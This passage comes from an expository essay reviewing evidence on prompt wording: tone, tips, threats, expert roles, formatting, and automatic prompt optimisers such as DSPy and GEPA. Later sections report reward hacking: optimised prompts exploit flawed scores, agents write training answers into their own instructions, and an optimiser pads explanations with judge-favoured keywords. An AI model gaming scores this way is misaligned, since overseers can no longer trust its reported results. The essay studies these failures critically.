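Meincke and colleagues list the ten questions that gained most from each phrase. "Please" gained a total of 315 percentage points on its ten best questions and lost 399 on its ten worst. Spread over 198 questions, the net loss of 84 points lowers the average by 0.4 of a point.

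Swings like these are most likely when the model gives two answers nearly equal probabilities. A small change in the prompt can then take the model from mostly right to mostly wrong, as it did with the restaurant's reviews. There is no obvious reason why "please" should shift the model towards right answers more often than wrong ones.

A prompt engineer can't exploit this without knowing in advance which questions do better with an order. But it may explain how folk rules arise from accurate observations. Somebody who happened to add "please" to a question like number 158 would see a large improvement and tell other people, while somebody with a question like number 105 would recommend giving orders.

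It is also uncertain whether courtesy changed the answers. The list compares only one polite sentence with one commanding one, and two equally polite sentences might produce equally large differences on individual questions.

### Rude prompts

The best-known evidence that rude prompts improve accuracy comes from a small experiment at Pennsylvania State University. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) gave GPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones, ten times each. Accuracy rose steadily from 80.8% with very polite openings such as "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" to 84.8% with very rude ones such as "Hey gofer, figure this out."

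Their p-values are tiny, but they calculated them across the ten runs instead of across the questions. Repeated runs can show that a difference is stable on these 50 questions, but not that it would appear on 50 others. The four-point difference amounts to two questions out of 50. If the rudest tone gained two correct answers and lost none, an exact test across questions would give p = 0.5. ChatGPT had generated both the questions and the answer key.

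The same two researchers then ran a much larger test. Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, put 570 questions from MMLU, an established test covering 57 subjects, to four models in seven tones, again with ten runs. The table shows accuracy for five of the tones:

| Model | Very polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
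| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 87.8% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.3% | 86.4% | 86.8% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.7% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 86.5% | 88.3% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 87.0% |

GPT-4o's four-point gain from extreme rudeness became a loss of 0.3 points when the test had eleven times as many questions. Both Gemini models did best with the neutral prompt and worst with the rude one. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) also contradicts the first study. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons across GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout.

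Tone had a larger effect on reply length, and therefore on cost. The shortest average reply was 13% shorter than the longest for GPT-5-nano and 44% shorter for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, Kumar told Quiroz-Gutierrez that rude and threatening language produces shorter responses and polite language longer ones. His figures mostly fit this, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its longest replies to the threat, and Flash-Lite gave by far its shortest to the neutral prompt.

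The prompts also differ in their instructions, not just their tone. The rude one tells the model not to "give any extra text", and the very rude one demands an answer "without any useless commentary". A polite request to be brief might have saved just as many tokens. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports the opposite effect, with impolite prompts adding more than 14 tokens to the average reply.

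### Tips and threats

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested the effect of offering money to 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people will work for pay, such as adding numbers, solving a small sudoku and counting the zeros in a table. One prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, another stated that there was no payment, and a third didn't mention money. Two more prompts told the model that it was a human participant, one with pay and one without. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each prompt, and only exact answers counted.

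Average accuracy was 68.6% with the promise of payment, 68.1% with the statement that there was no payment, and 68.5% with no mention of money. The two "human" prompts scored 68.6% each. With 3,680 attempts per prompt, these results are good evidence against an average gain of more than two or three points.

The researchers also compared the prompts for each model on each task, because an average could hide offers of money improving some models' results and worsening others'. Most differences were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20, and a model that gained on one task often lost on another. The pattern looks like chance, although 20 attempts are too few to rule out a real effect on a particular task.

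Belotti and colleagues explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust, because each query triggers a fixed computation. That is roughly true of a single token, but a longer reply takes more computation. In Kumar and Dobariya's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote 80% more after a polite prompt than after a neutral one, though it scored half a point lower. A model can evidently do more or less work, but the promise of 50 cents didn't increase the amount of useful work.

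Kumar and Dobariya told each model that its "environment will be wiped and permanently terminated" if it chose the wrong option. Compared with the neutral prompt, this threat raised accuracy by 0.9 points for GPT-4o and 0.5 for GPT-5-nano, but lowered it by 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.2 for Flash-Lite. Brin, whose company makes the two Gemini models, had recommended threatening all models with violence. The researchers didn't test threats of violence, but their results give little reason to try them.

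The makers of Asimov's robot Speedy designed it to give more weight to an urgent order. Nobody has designed language models that way, and so far users who say they are stressed or offer a tip seem to get about the same answers as anyone else.

### Expert roles

Telling a model to act as a cardiologist doesn't give it medical knowledge it lacks, as Germani and Spitale (2026) point out in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*. People usually hope it will lead the model to use more of the knowledge it has. But *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which personas in the system prompt did not reliably improve answers to factual questions.

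Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert roles could reduce accuracy. They studied six open models, and the overall score on MMLU was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly counted one outcome below 3 among the 36 and answered 35/36, but with the role of a mathematics expert it counted nine.

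The same study found that roles helped when the task was to behave in a certain way rather than recall facts. A "Safety Monitor" role raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, although this role is close to an instruction to refuse. Hu and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recall, which would explain both results.

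They also compared roles that matched the subject with random roles, which few people who recommend expert roles do. For Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary assistant model, the matching expert generally beat a random persona. For two models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the matching expert had no advantage. Every persona improved those models' scores for reasoning, coding and science, so apparently any long introduction would have had the same effect.

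People often assign a role because they want a professional's kind of answer, which a multiple-choice test can't measure. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, collected real requests in which users had given a chatbot a role, and wrote a version of each without the role. They continued both versions for three to five turns with a simulated user. A language model graded the replies against checklists, and ordinary software checked strict instructions such as a ban on commas. These are the changes, in percentage points, when the prompt included the role, for five of their eight models:

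| Model | Expert depth | Correctness in the subject | Strict instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | −20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −17.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | −29.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +9.1 | −28.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | −30.1 |

The last column is the most reliable, because counting commas requires no judgement. The gains in depth may be real, but the judge is a language model and might also give higher scores to replies that sound like a specialist's. Ji and colleagues also warn that roles encourage unsupported details, such as invented references. Their evidence is thin, since the score for avoiding such details changed by less than 2.5 points in every model and improved slightly in two.

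*Principled Personas* (2025) proposes a sensible minimum standard, that an expert role should not make a model worse at the expert's own subject. Expert roles fail this standard in the MMLU results. A role can still be a quick way to set an answer's vocabulary and priorities, as long as someone checks that the model still follows the rest of the prompt.

### Formatting and crude scoring

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 points between two equivalent layouts. That figure is still widely quoted, but it is the extreme case. Across 53 tasks and several models, the median gap between the best and worst of ten layouts was 7.5 points.

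Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a model's output changes when the wording or layout of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so there was no single best layout for a prompt engineer to learn. They recommended that researchers report a range of scores across layouts instead of a single score.

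Part of the problem was that Sclar and colleagues mostly scored whichever permitted answer had the highest probability as the model's choice. If a model is about to write "The answer is B," its first token will almost certainly be "The", and the tiny probabilities left for "A", "B", "C" and "D" may have little to do with the answer it would have given. If another layout leads the model to start with the letter, its score can jump even though its answer is the same.

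Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much this matters by testing seven models with twelve wordings of each prompt. Under rigid scoring, Google's Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% on a set of school science questions, depending on the wording. When a second language model judged whether the replies matched the correct answer, Gemma-2 averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible across twelve wordings with that standard deviation. A range of 1.7 would fit.) The ranking of four open models was also much more stable under the judge.

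This argument is persuasive about averages, but individual answers still changed with the wording. Hua and colleagues had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each set. On GPQA Diamond, the set that the Wharton researchers used, all twelve wordings received the same grade on only 52% of the questions. On the rest, some wordings produced a right answer and others a wrong one. The researchers count this as high agreement, but it may not seem high to a user with only one question to ask.

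Replacing rigid scoring with an LLM judge moves some of the sensitivity to wording into the judge's own prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines how rephrasing a judge's instructions affects whether different models agree on their scores.

The evidence on newer models is patchy, but it suggests that their average sensitivity to wording is now modest when the meaning stays fixed. GPT-5-nano's accuracy varied by only 0.8 points across Kumar and Dobariya's seven tones. In *KairosAgent* (2026), rewording an agent's instructions for using its tools changed accuracy by at most 1.95 points, in no consistent direction. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still calls prompt sensitivity well documented, but its most striking example, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later models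 need carefully made examples less often but can still react strongly to the output format, the available tools and the order of a conversation. Several of these are real differences in the task, which a model should react to.

### Advice that carries information

The additions that fail these tests, such as "please", a promise of 50 cents or a threat of deletion, give the model no information about what a good answer would contain. The formatting instruction in the Wharton experiment and the furniture shop's delivery times do provide such information. An expert role gives some information about style and audience, which are mostly what it changes, but none about the facts.

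Germani and Spitale fairly summarize current advice, which is to state the task and the audience, specify the structure and length of the answer, and add background only when it would change the output. They argue for these rules without testing them. Supplying missing facts, such as the shop's refund policy, hardly needs an experiment to justify it. The system prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues compared provide good evidence for stating clear goals. Telling GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first removed most of its flattery, though it also made the model somewhat less warm. Worked examples have had more mixed results. They greatly improved PaLM's arithmetic in 2022 but made DeepSeek-R1 worse in 2025, so a prompt engineer has to test them on each model.

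Most of this depends more on knowing the subject than on skill at phrasing. Germani and Spitale argue that an expert can supply the right evidence and recognise errors in the reply. A non-expert can still ask for primary sources or the strongest opposing arguments, but will find it harder to tell whether the model has supplied them properly. A cardiologist who has never heard of prompt engineering could well get a better clinical summary than a prompt engineer who tells the model to be a cardiologist.

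Most of these experiments used short questions with one right answer, so they are a poor guide to the tone or character of a reply, and a worse one to long tasks. IBTimes UK's *You Should Be Nice to AI* (2026) reports New York Times reporter Erin Griffith's suggestion that politeness could help AI agents deliver better results, but also cites experts who think clear goals and constructive feedback matter more. Neither side offers measurements. But a long task could magnify an effect too small for any of these experiments to detect. If an agent must complete 100 steps in a row, and a phrase lowers its success rate at each step from 99% to 98.5%, its chance of finishing falls from 37% to 22%.

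## Programs that write prompts, compared with a human expert

The experiments on politeness, threats and expert roles tested wordings that people had thought of. A prompt optimiser is a program that writes, scores and revises prompts, so it can try many more wordings. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) compared one with an expert on a difficult task and recorded nearly everything the expert tried.

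### Twenty hours on one prompt

The task was to find signs of entrapment in posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. Entrapment is a desire to escape an unbearable situation combined with a belief that there is no way out, and it is an important warning sign of a suicidal crisis. Two trained coders labelled 221 posts. The expert, Sander Schulhoff, received a short description of entrapment and 121 of the labelled posts, and the other 100 were for the final test.

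Schulhoff's work took 47 recorded steps and about 20 hours. He judged each prompt by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really show entrapment) and recall (the share of posts showing entrapment that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

He started from a score of zero because the model didn't return usable labels. It often gave mental health advice instead, which he solved by switching to another version of GPT-4. These are some of the prompts he tried after that:

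| Prompt | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of entrapment and a yes-or-no question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| The same, with ten labelled posts | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt: ten posts with reasoning, and a professor's email pasted in twice | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Best prompt with the email only once | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Best prompt with different names in the email | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
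| Best prompt without the email | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

The model wrote the reasoning in the best prompt. Schulhoff had it label each of the ten posts, then asked it to explain the labels it got right. When it got one wrong, he gave it the correct label and asked it to explain that instead. The explanations then went into the prompt as worked examples.

The email explained the goals of the project, and Schulhoff had accidentally pasted it in twice. Removing the second copy made the prompt perform worse, and so did replacing the names with random ones. Schulhoff and colleagues see this as a sign that prompting is still a "black art", but the drops may be partly luck. They report that running the same prompt again could change F1 by as much as 0.04. The first prompt in the table found every post that showed entrapment, and three quarters of its flags were wrong, so at most 30 of the 121 posts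 showed entrapment. The fall in recall from 0.86 to 0.74 is therefore about three posts. Schulhoff had also tried dozens of prompts on the same posts and kept the best, which tends to favour a prompt that happened to do well on those posts.

One of his changes was a mistake for a different reason. The model was flagging too many posts, so he told it to flag only those whose writers explicitly said they felt trapped, and this instruction stayed in his best prompt. Clinical experts who had read the posts knew that entrapment can be implicit. Missing somebody at risk may also be much worse than a false alarm, yet F1 gives precision and recall equal weight.

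The researchers then tried DSPy, a framework from Stanford that includes several prompt optimisers. Over 16 iterations, it built prompts from labelled posts and reasoning the model had written. The best prompt had 15 labelled posts and one example with reasoning, and used neither the email nor the mistaken instruction. It scored 0.548 on the 100 test posts, much better than Schulhoff's own prompts, with a precision of 0.385 and a recall of 0.952. He told the podcast Latent Space that he had expected prompting to remain a human job for quite a while, until "DSPy beat me in 10 minutes".

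The comparison isn't quite fair to the human expert, because DSPy worked with a different version of GPT-4. The test was also small. The scores are possible only if 21 of the 100 posts showed entrapment and the prompt found 20 of them, with 32 false alarms. One more miss would have lowered recall by almost five points.

Schulhoff and colleagues conclude that automation combined with human revision worked best, based on a DSPy prompt that a person modified slightly. The conclusion is plausible, but testing one modified prompt on 100 posts can't establish it.

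### How a prompt optimiser works

In *DSPy*, Khattab, Zaharia and Potts (2024) complain that people who "wouldn't dream of setting classifier weights by hand" endlessly fiddle with prompts. With their framework, a developer specifies the inputs and outputs of each step in a system and supplies examples and a scoring method. An optimiser then searches for the prompt.

Automatic prompt search is older than DSPy. Some methods searched over individual tokens or used gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) note in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that these methods find prompts that work but that people can't read. Other methods have a language model write the candidates in ordinary English. OPRO, a Google DeepMind method from 2023, showed a model earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better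 one. ProTeGi, from the same year, had the model first describe what was wrong with the current prompt.

GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, builds on both ideas. In outline it works like this:

```
pool = [starting prompt]
score the starting prompt on every validation example
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent = pick a prompt from the pool
    run parent on a few training examples
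    child = a model's revision of parent, after it reads
            the replies, their scores and any comments
    if child beats parent on the same training examples:
        score child on every validation example
        add child to the pool
return the prompt with the best average validation score
```

Suppose the furniture shop wants to know which customers need a phone call today. It has labelled six messages for validation and others for training. The starting prompt, A, is "Does this customer need a call today? Answer yes or no."

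| Validation message | Correct | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wardrobe fell and hit my son. | Yes | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| The cot's side rail seems a bit loose. | Yes | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| I am FURIOUS. These cushions are beige, not cream! | No | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Do you sell lamps? | No | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| You're delivering tomorrow, but I've moved. | Yes | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| URGENT!!! When does the sale start? | No | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

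In the first round, the program runs A on three training messages, and two of the answers are wrong. A second model reads the results and writes that A makes the first model judge by tone. It proposes B, "Answer yes only if somebody could get hurt. Ignore the customer's tone." B gets all three training messages right, so the program scores it on the validation messages, where it gets five out of six right, compared with three for A.

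GEPA keeps A because it is the only prompt that gets the delivery message right, whereas an optimiser that always revises its best prompt would no longer use A. GEPA drops a prompt only if another does at least as well on every validation example and better on at least one. It then picks the next prompt to revise at random, and each prompt's chance is proportional to the number of examples on which it has the best score, including ties. A has the best score on three examples and B on five, so their chances are 3/8 and 5/8.

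Suppose the program picks B in the second round, and B fails on a training message from a customer who needs to cancel an order before it ships that afternoon. The reflecting model identifies that B doesn't account for deadlines and generates C: "Answer yes if somebody could get hurt or if tomorrow would be too late. Ignore the customer's tone." C gets all six validation messages right, so the program can drop both A and B.

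C is a sensible prompt, and the shop can see why it works. But six out of six is weak evidence of accuracy, because a prompt that is right only 61% of the time would get the same score in about one test out of twenty.

Agrawal and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which prompt to revise, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on four tasks. The average score rose from 48.8 to 54.9 when the program always revised its best prompt, and to 61.3 with GEPA's method. After finding one good strategy, the program using the first method tended to spend the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

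### GEPA and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek-R1. Each rollout in the table is one scored attempt at a task. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts per task.

| Task | Qwen3 8B at the start | After GRPO | With GEPA's prompts | GEPA rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
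| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from another model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA raised scores by 9.6 points on average, and GRPO raised them by 3.7. The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Over complete runs, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO on average.

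GEPA's largest gains came on tasks where the model had been given very little guidance. For the second search in HotpotQA, the starting prompt only told the model to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version tells it to search for what is missing. If the summary describes a small parish but the question is about the population of the whole region, the model should search for the region. A careful person might have written the same instruction after reading enough failed searches. GRPO did better on AIME, where the model needed more mathematical skill, which no explanation of the task would have supplied.

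GEPA also had more information than GRPO. Its reflecting model could read comments on each attempt, such as which requirements a reply had failed, while GRPO received only a number. Being able to use comments is an advantage, but somebody has to write the program that produces them.

Other researchers have found reinforcement learning harder to beat. In two of the three settings that Biddulph and Carroll studied, no prompt fully matched reinforcement learning, although it needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5 at checking citations, but it still did worse than the most capable models.

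*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares GEPA with a manually written prompt on a set of mathematics problems. GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8%, while the manual prompt gained 2.0 points, which could be chance. GEPA's prompt told the model to give only the final answer and to use exact values instead of decimals, so part of the gain came from putting correct answers in the form the scoring program expected, not from better mathematics. That formatting is still useful to anyone whose software has to read the answers.

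The evidence on whether these prompts work with other models is mixed. Agrawal and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 Mini gained 9.0 points from prompts GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, compared with 12.2 from prompts written for that model. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), a GEPA prompt got the best results from DeepSeek-V3.2, the model it was written for, but ordinary hand-written prompts beat it on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A developer who changes models should expect to run the optimiser again, which is much less work than spending another 20 hours writing prompts by hand.

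### The Star Trek prompt

Some automatic prompts are less sensible than GEPA's advice about parishes. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, had three open models optimise their own system prompts for grade-school mathematics. The strangest result, from Llama2-70B, was a system prompt that began "Command, we need you to plot a course through this turbulence" and opened the model's answer with an entry in a captain's log.

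IEEE Spectrum's *AI Prompt Engineering Is Dead* reported that acting as Captain Kirk had apparently helped Llama2-70B with mathematics. Battle and Gollapudi's own figures don't support this. With the Star Trek prompt, the model scored 66% on the 50 questions used to optimise the prompt and 52% on 50 others. With no system prompt, it scored 60% on those other questions.

Battle and Gollapudi compared the Star Trek prompt with the best of 60 combinations of hand-written phrases such as "You are highly intelligent" and "This will be fun!" The best combination scored 68% on the second set of questions and 44% on the first. But they had picked it for its score on the second set, and each prompt did better on the questions used to choose it. When they averaged the two sets, the Star Trek prompt led by 59% to 56%.

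An optimiser can select a bizarre prompt that isn't especially good. If many prompts do about equally well, any one of them may score highest, and the program isn't designed to favour those that sound normal.

Agrawal and colleagues gave a stranger and more convincing example when they reversed GEPA's score so that it searched for prompts that made a model fail. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions but added that honey never spoils, the Nile is the longest river, and dolphins sleep with one eye open. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10% over 150 attempts. In most of its replies, the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of replacing it with a number. Few people would have thought to test facts about honey, and the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

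### Agents that revise their own instructions

By 2026, researchers were applying the same loop to agents that edit their own instructions. The agent in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) rewrites its rules, skills and plans after reading records of its attempts. It keeps the best version only if that version improves its score on separate examples, and otherwise returns to having no added instructions. The agent in *SePO* (2026) writes prompts for other agents and also revises its own prompt. SePO beat a manual chain-of-thought prompt by 4.49 points on average.

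An improvement that an agent reports about itself may be much too large. Suppose it writes four new prompts, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 16 examples. If their errors are independent, the best of the four will score about 1.03 standard errors above its true accuracy on average:

16 examples: 1.03 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 16) = 0.118, or about 12 points

256 examples: 1.03 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 256) = 0.029, or about 3 points

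The agent would record an improvement even though nothing had improved. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder at an auction has often overestimated the prize the most.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the winner's curse by also scoring prompts on 600 examples that were not used to choose them. In their main experiments, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of the proposed rewrites were better than the current prompt.

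GEPA's validation scores also overstated its gains. With 16 validation examples, the reported gain at sorting bank customers' questions was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2. At sorting general questions by type, the reported gain was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. (Agrawal and colleagues avoided this problem in the GEPA paper by measuring their results on separate test questions.) Using 256 examples brought the reported gains within 3 points of the real ones, but the prompts were no better, because scoring each candidate used more of the budget and left less for trying new ones.

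Hu and Tang recommend testing the first and last prompts on examples that the loop has never used. Sixty-four examples are enough to remove the bias on average, but a single estimate will still be off by about 6 points. Checking an agent's reported gain of 3 points takes a few hundred examples.

Agents can also improve their scores by cheating. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) warns that without safeguards, agents tend to write the answers to training tasks into their own instructions. Testing on new examples would expose this, since the memorised answers would not help.

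### When the score is wrong

New examples don't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser whose score came from another language model, which judged the explanation given for each answer. The judge heavily favoured certain keywords, so the optimiser added an instruction to start every explanation with standard text full of them, which raised the scores without improving the explanations.

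The judge's labels matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. The judge's prompt had the same problem as Battle and Gollapudi's.

Biddulph and Carroll studied this kind of exploitation, called reward hacking, by giving GEPA deliberately flawed scores. In one setting, simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true. The score rewarded agreement if earlier conversations showed that the user trusted AI uncritically, and a reasonable answer if they showed that the user was sceptical. In another setting, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and the score rewarded the model for giving that answer.

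GEPA found prompts that exploited these flaws in the scoring, and the prompts usually described the trick in plain English. The researchers then had a language model delete the lines that described it. The flawed score fell, but the model did better by the standard they cared about and kept some of its legitimate improvements. Models that had learned the same tricks through reinforcement learning mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. OpenAI could not have removed GPT-4o's flattery by deleting lines, because the flattery came from the model's weights, which contain no readable instructions.

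This is a good argument for keeping learned behaviour in prompts where possible, but it has limits. Biddulph and Carroll told the model that did the deleting what trick to look for, but a developer may not know this. In most of their runs, they also asked the optimiser to look for exploits, because the models seemed reluctant to suggest them. They tested only one model with the optimised prompts. In rare cases, a prompt caused the bad behaviour without describing it.

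### What is left to people

Rick Battle told IEEE Spectrum that nobody should optimise prompts by hand again. He said to "just develop a scoring metric" and let the model optimise itself. Simon Willison wrote on his *Prompt engineering* page that this was possibly the biggest abuse of the word "just" he had ever seen, because developing such a metric is one of the hardest problems in the field.

The entrapment study supports Willison. DSPy did what the researchers asked and found a prompt with a high F1. On the test posts, it missed one person and raised 32 false alarms. Flagging all 100 posts would have missed nobody and raised 79 false alarms. DSPy's prompt has a much higher F1, 0.548 to 0.347, but the choice is between missing one person and having somebody read 47 more posts unnecessarily. No optimiser can make that choice for a crisis service. A service with enough staff might well read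 the posts, while one with too few might have to accept the miss.

People also have to supply the examples. Schulhoff told Latent Space that DSPy needs correct labels, which makes open-ended tasks such as writing a newsletter much harder to optimise. Using a language model as the judge avoids this problem, but then somebody has to check its judgements. Trained coders produced the entrapment labels, and if they had counted only explicit statements, DSPy would have learned Schulhoff's mistake from their labels.

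*AskALCF* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from users of a supercomputing centre. It has a sensible division of labour, in which experts correct the system's decisions about where to send a question and write down their reasons, and the system turns those reasons into proposed changes to its instructions. It accepts a change only if the change fixes the cases it was meant to fix without making others worse. The test uses a fixed set of expert answers, so the system can't improve its score by changing the standard.

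People can still help with the wording, before or after the optimiser runs. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another model's use of tools. It improved the two main scores by 1.5 and 2.8 points, but made the prompt four and a half times as long. Someone who knew the task could probably shorten it. In Every's *I've Stopped Writing Prompts. DSPy Does It Better*, a professional prompt engineer with five years' experience says he now sends clients prompts optimised by DSPy, and has mostly stopped trying to write better ones himself, though he still can with enough effort.

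## The proposal to treat prompting as a behavioural science

A prompt optimiser can find a prompt that works without anybody learning why. Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, think researchers look down on prompting because they associate it with this sort of tuning. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025), they call such tuning "prompt engineering" and contrast it with "prompt science", which uses prompts to discover and confirm regularities in how models behave.

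Under the proposal, prompt science must make falsifiable claims, such as the claim that adding "Let's think step by step" improves accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. This claim is falsifiable, but OpenAI now warns developers that the phrase can hinder its reasoning models, so a better version would name the models it covers.

In practice, tuning and prompt science often overlap. Sander Schulhoff was tuning when he spent 20 hours on his entrapment prompt. But when he removed the professor's email and recall fell, he had run a small experiment on the email's effect. To make it prompt science, he would have needed a hypothesis about why the email helped, and other posts and models to test it on.

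### Exploring and confirming

Holtzman and Tan divide prompt science into exploratory prompting, which looks for new behaviour, and prompting studies, which vary prompts systematically to test a hypothesis. In 2023, Microsoft researchers explored an early version of GPT-4 and reported surprising abilities, such as writing a small 3D game from scratch. Thomas McCoy and colleagues then tested how far some of GPT-4's abilities extended.

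One test used the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of three turns "cat" into "fdw". GPT-4 did far worse with other shifts than with 1, 3 and 13, which people commonly use on the internet. It also had trouble encoding messages in a cipher that it could decode. If it had learned the general procedure, a shift of four should have been about as easy as a shift of three, and encoding about as easy as decoding. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on patterns that were common in its training data, and a single accuracy score for one cipher would not have revealed it.

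Holtzman and Tan compare such work to meeting an intelligent alien species. People would learn things from playing simple card games with the aliens that would be hard to learn by dissecting them. The analogy is a good argument for behavioural experiments. It also suggests a limit of prompt engineering, because someone who plays only to win will learn only as much about the aliens as winning requires.

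"Prompting as Scientific Inquiry" goes too far when it credits prompting with first unlocking nearly every major capability of language models. Researchers did discover few-shot learning and chain of thought by writing prompts. But chain of thought didn't help smaller models, so researchers could discover it only after someone had trained a large enough one.

### Machine psychology

The idea of studying machines in this way is older than ChatGPT. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), in 2019 a team of computational, behavioural and cognitive scientists described a new field called machine behaviour and compared it to psychology and ethology, the study of animal behaviour. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart proposed the name "machine psychology" for work on language models. The revised version of his proposal, *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff,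 Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), is the fullest statement of the programme.

A benchmark measures how well a model performs. Machine psychologists want to know what ability or strategy produces that performance, so they can predict what the model will do in other situations. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend starting from a hypothesis of the form "if the model has trait X, it will do Y, and otherwise it will do Z".

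An experiment that tests whether a model has X by checking whether it does Y can mislead in either direction. The model may do Y for some reason other than X, which is why experiments need controls. It may also have X and still fail to do Y, as people do when they slip up on an easy sum. When the examples in its prompt gave only answers without working, PaLM failed many word problems that it had the ability to solve.

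Hagendorff and colleagues are wary of simply asking a model about itself. Its answers to questions about personality or morality depend so heavily on the prompt that the researchers recommend treating these answers as facts about the model with a particular system prompt, not about the model in general.

Proponents also acknowledge faults in their field. Many studies use the exact wording of published psychology experiments, which may have been in the models' training data. Many use only a handful of prompts, chosen for convenience. Models can also favour whatever comes last in the prompt, words that are common in their training data, or the label that appears most often among the examples, and careless researchers can mistake any of these biases for a psychological trait. *MacBehaviour* (2024), which introduces software for running such experiments, adds that there is no standard procedure.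 Teams differ in whether they put instructions in the system prompt or the user's message, and whether they ask all their questions in one conversation or start a new one each time. Two teams could easily get different results from what looks like the same experiment.

### What animal research got wrong

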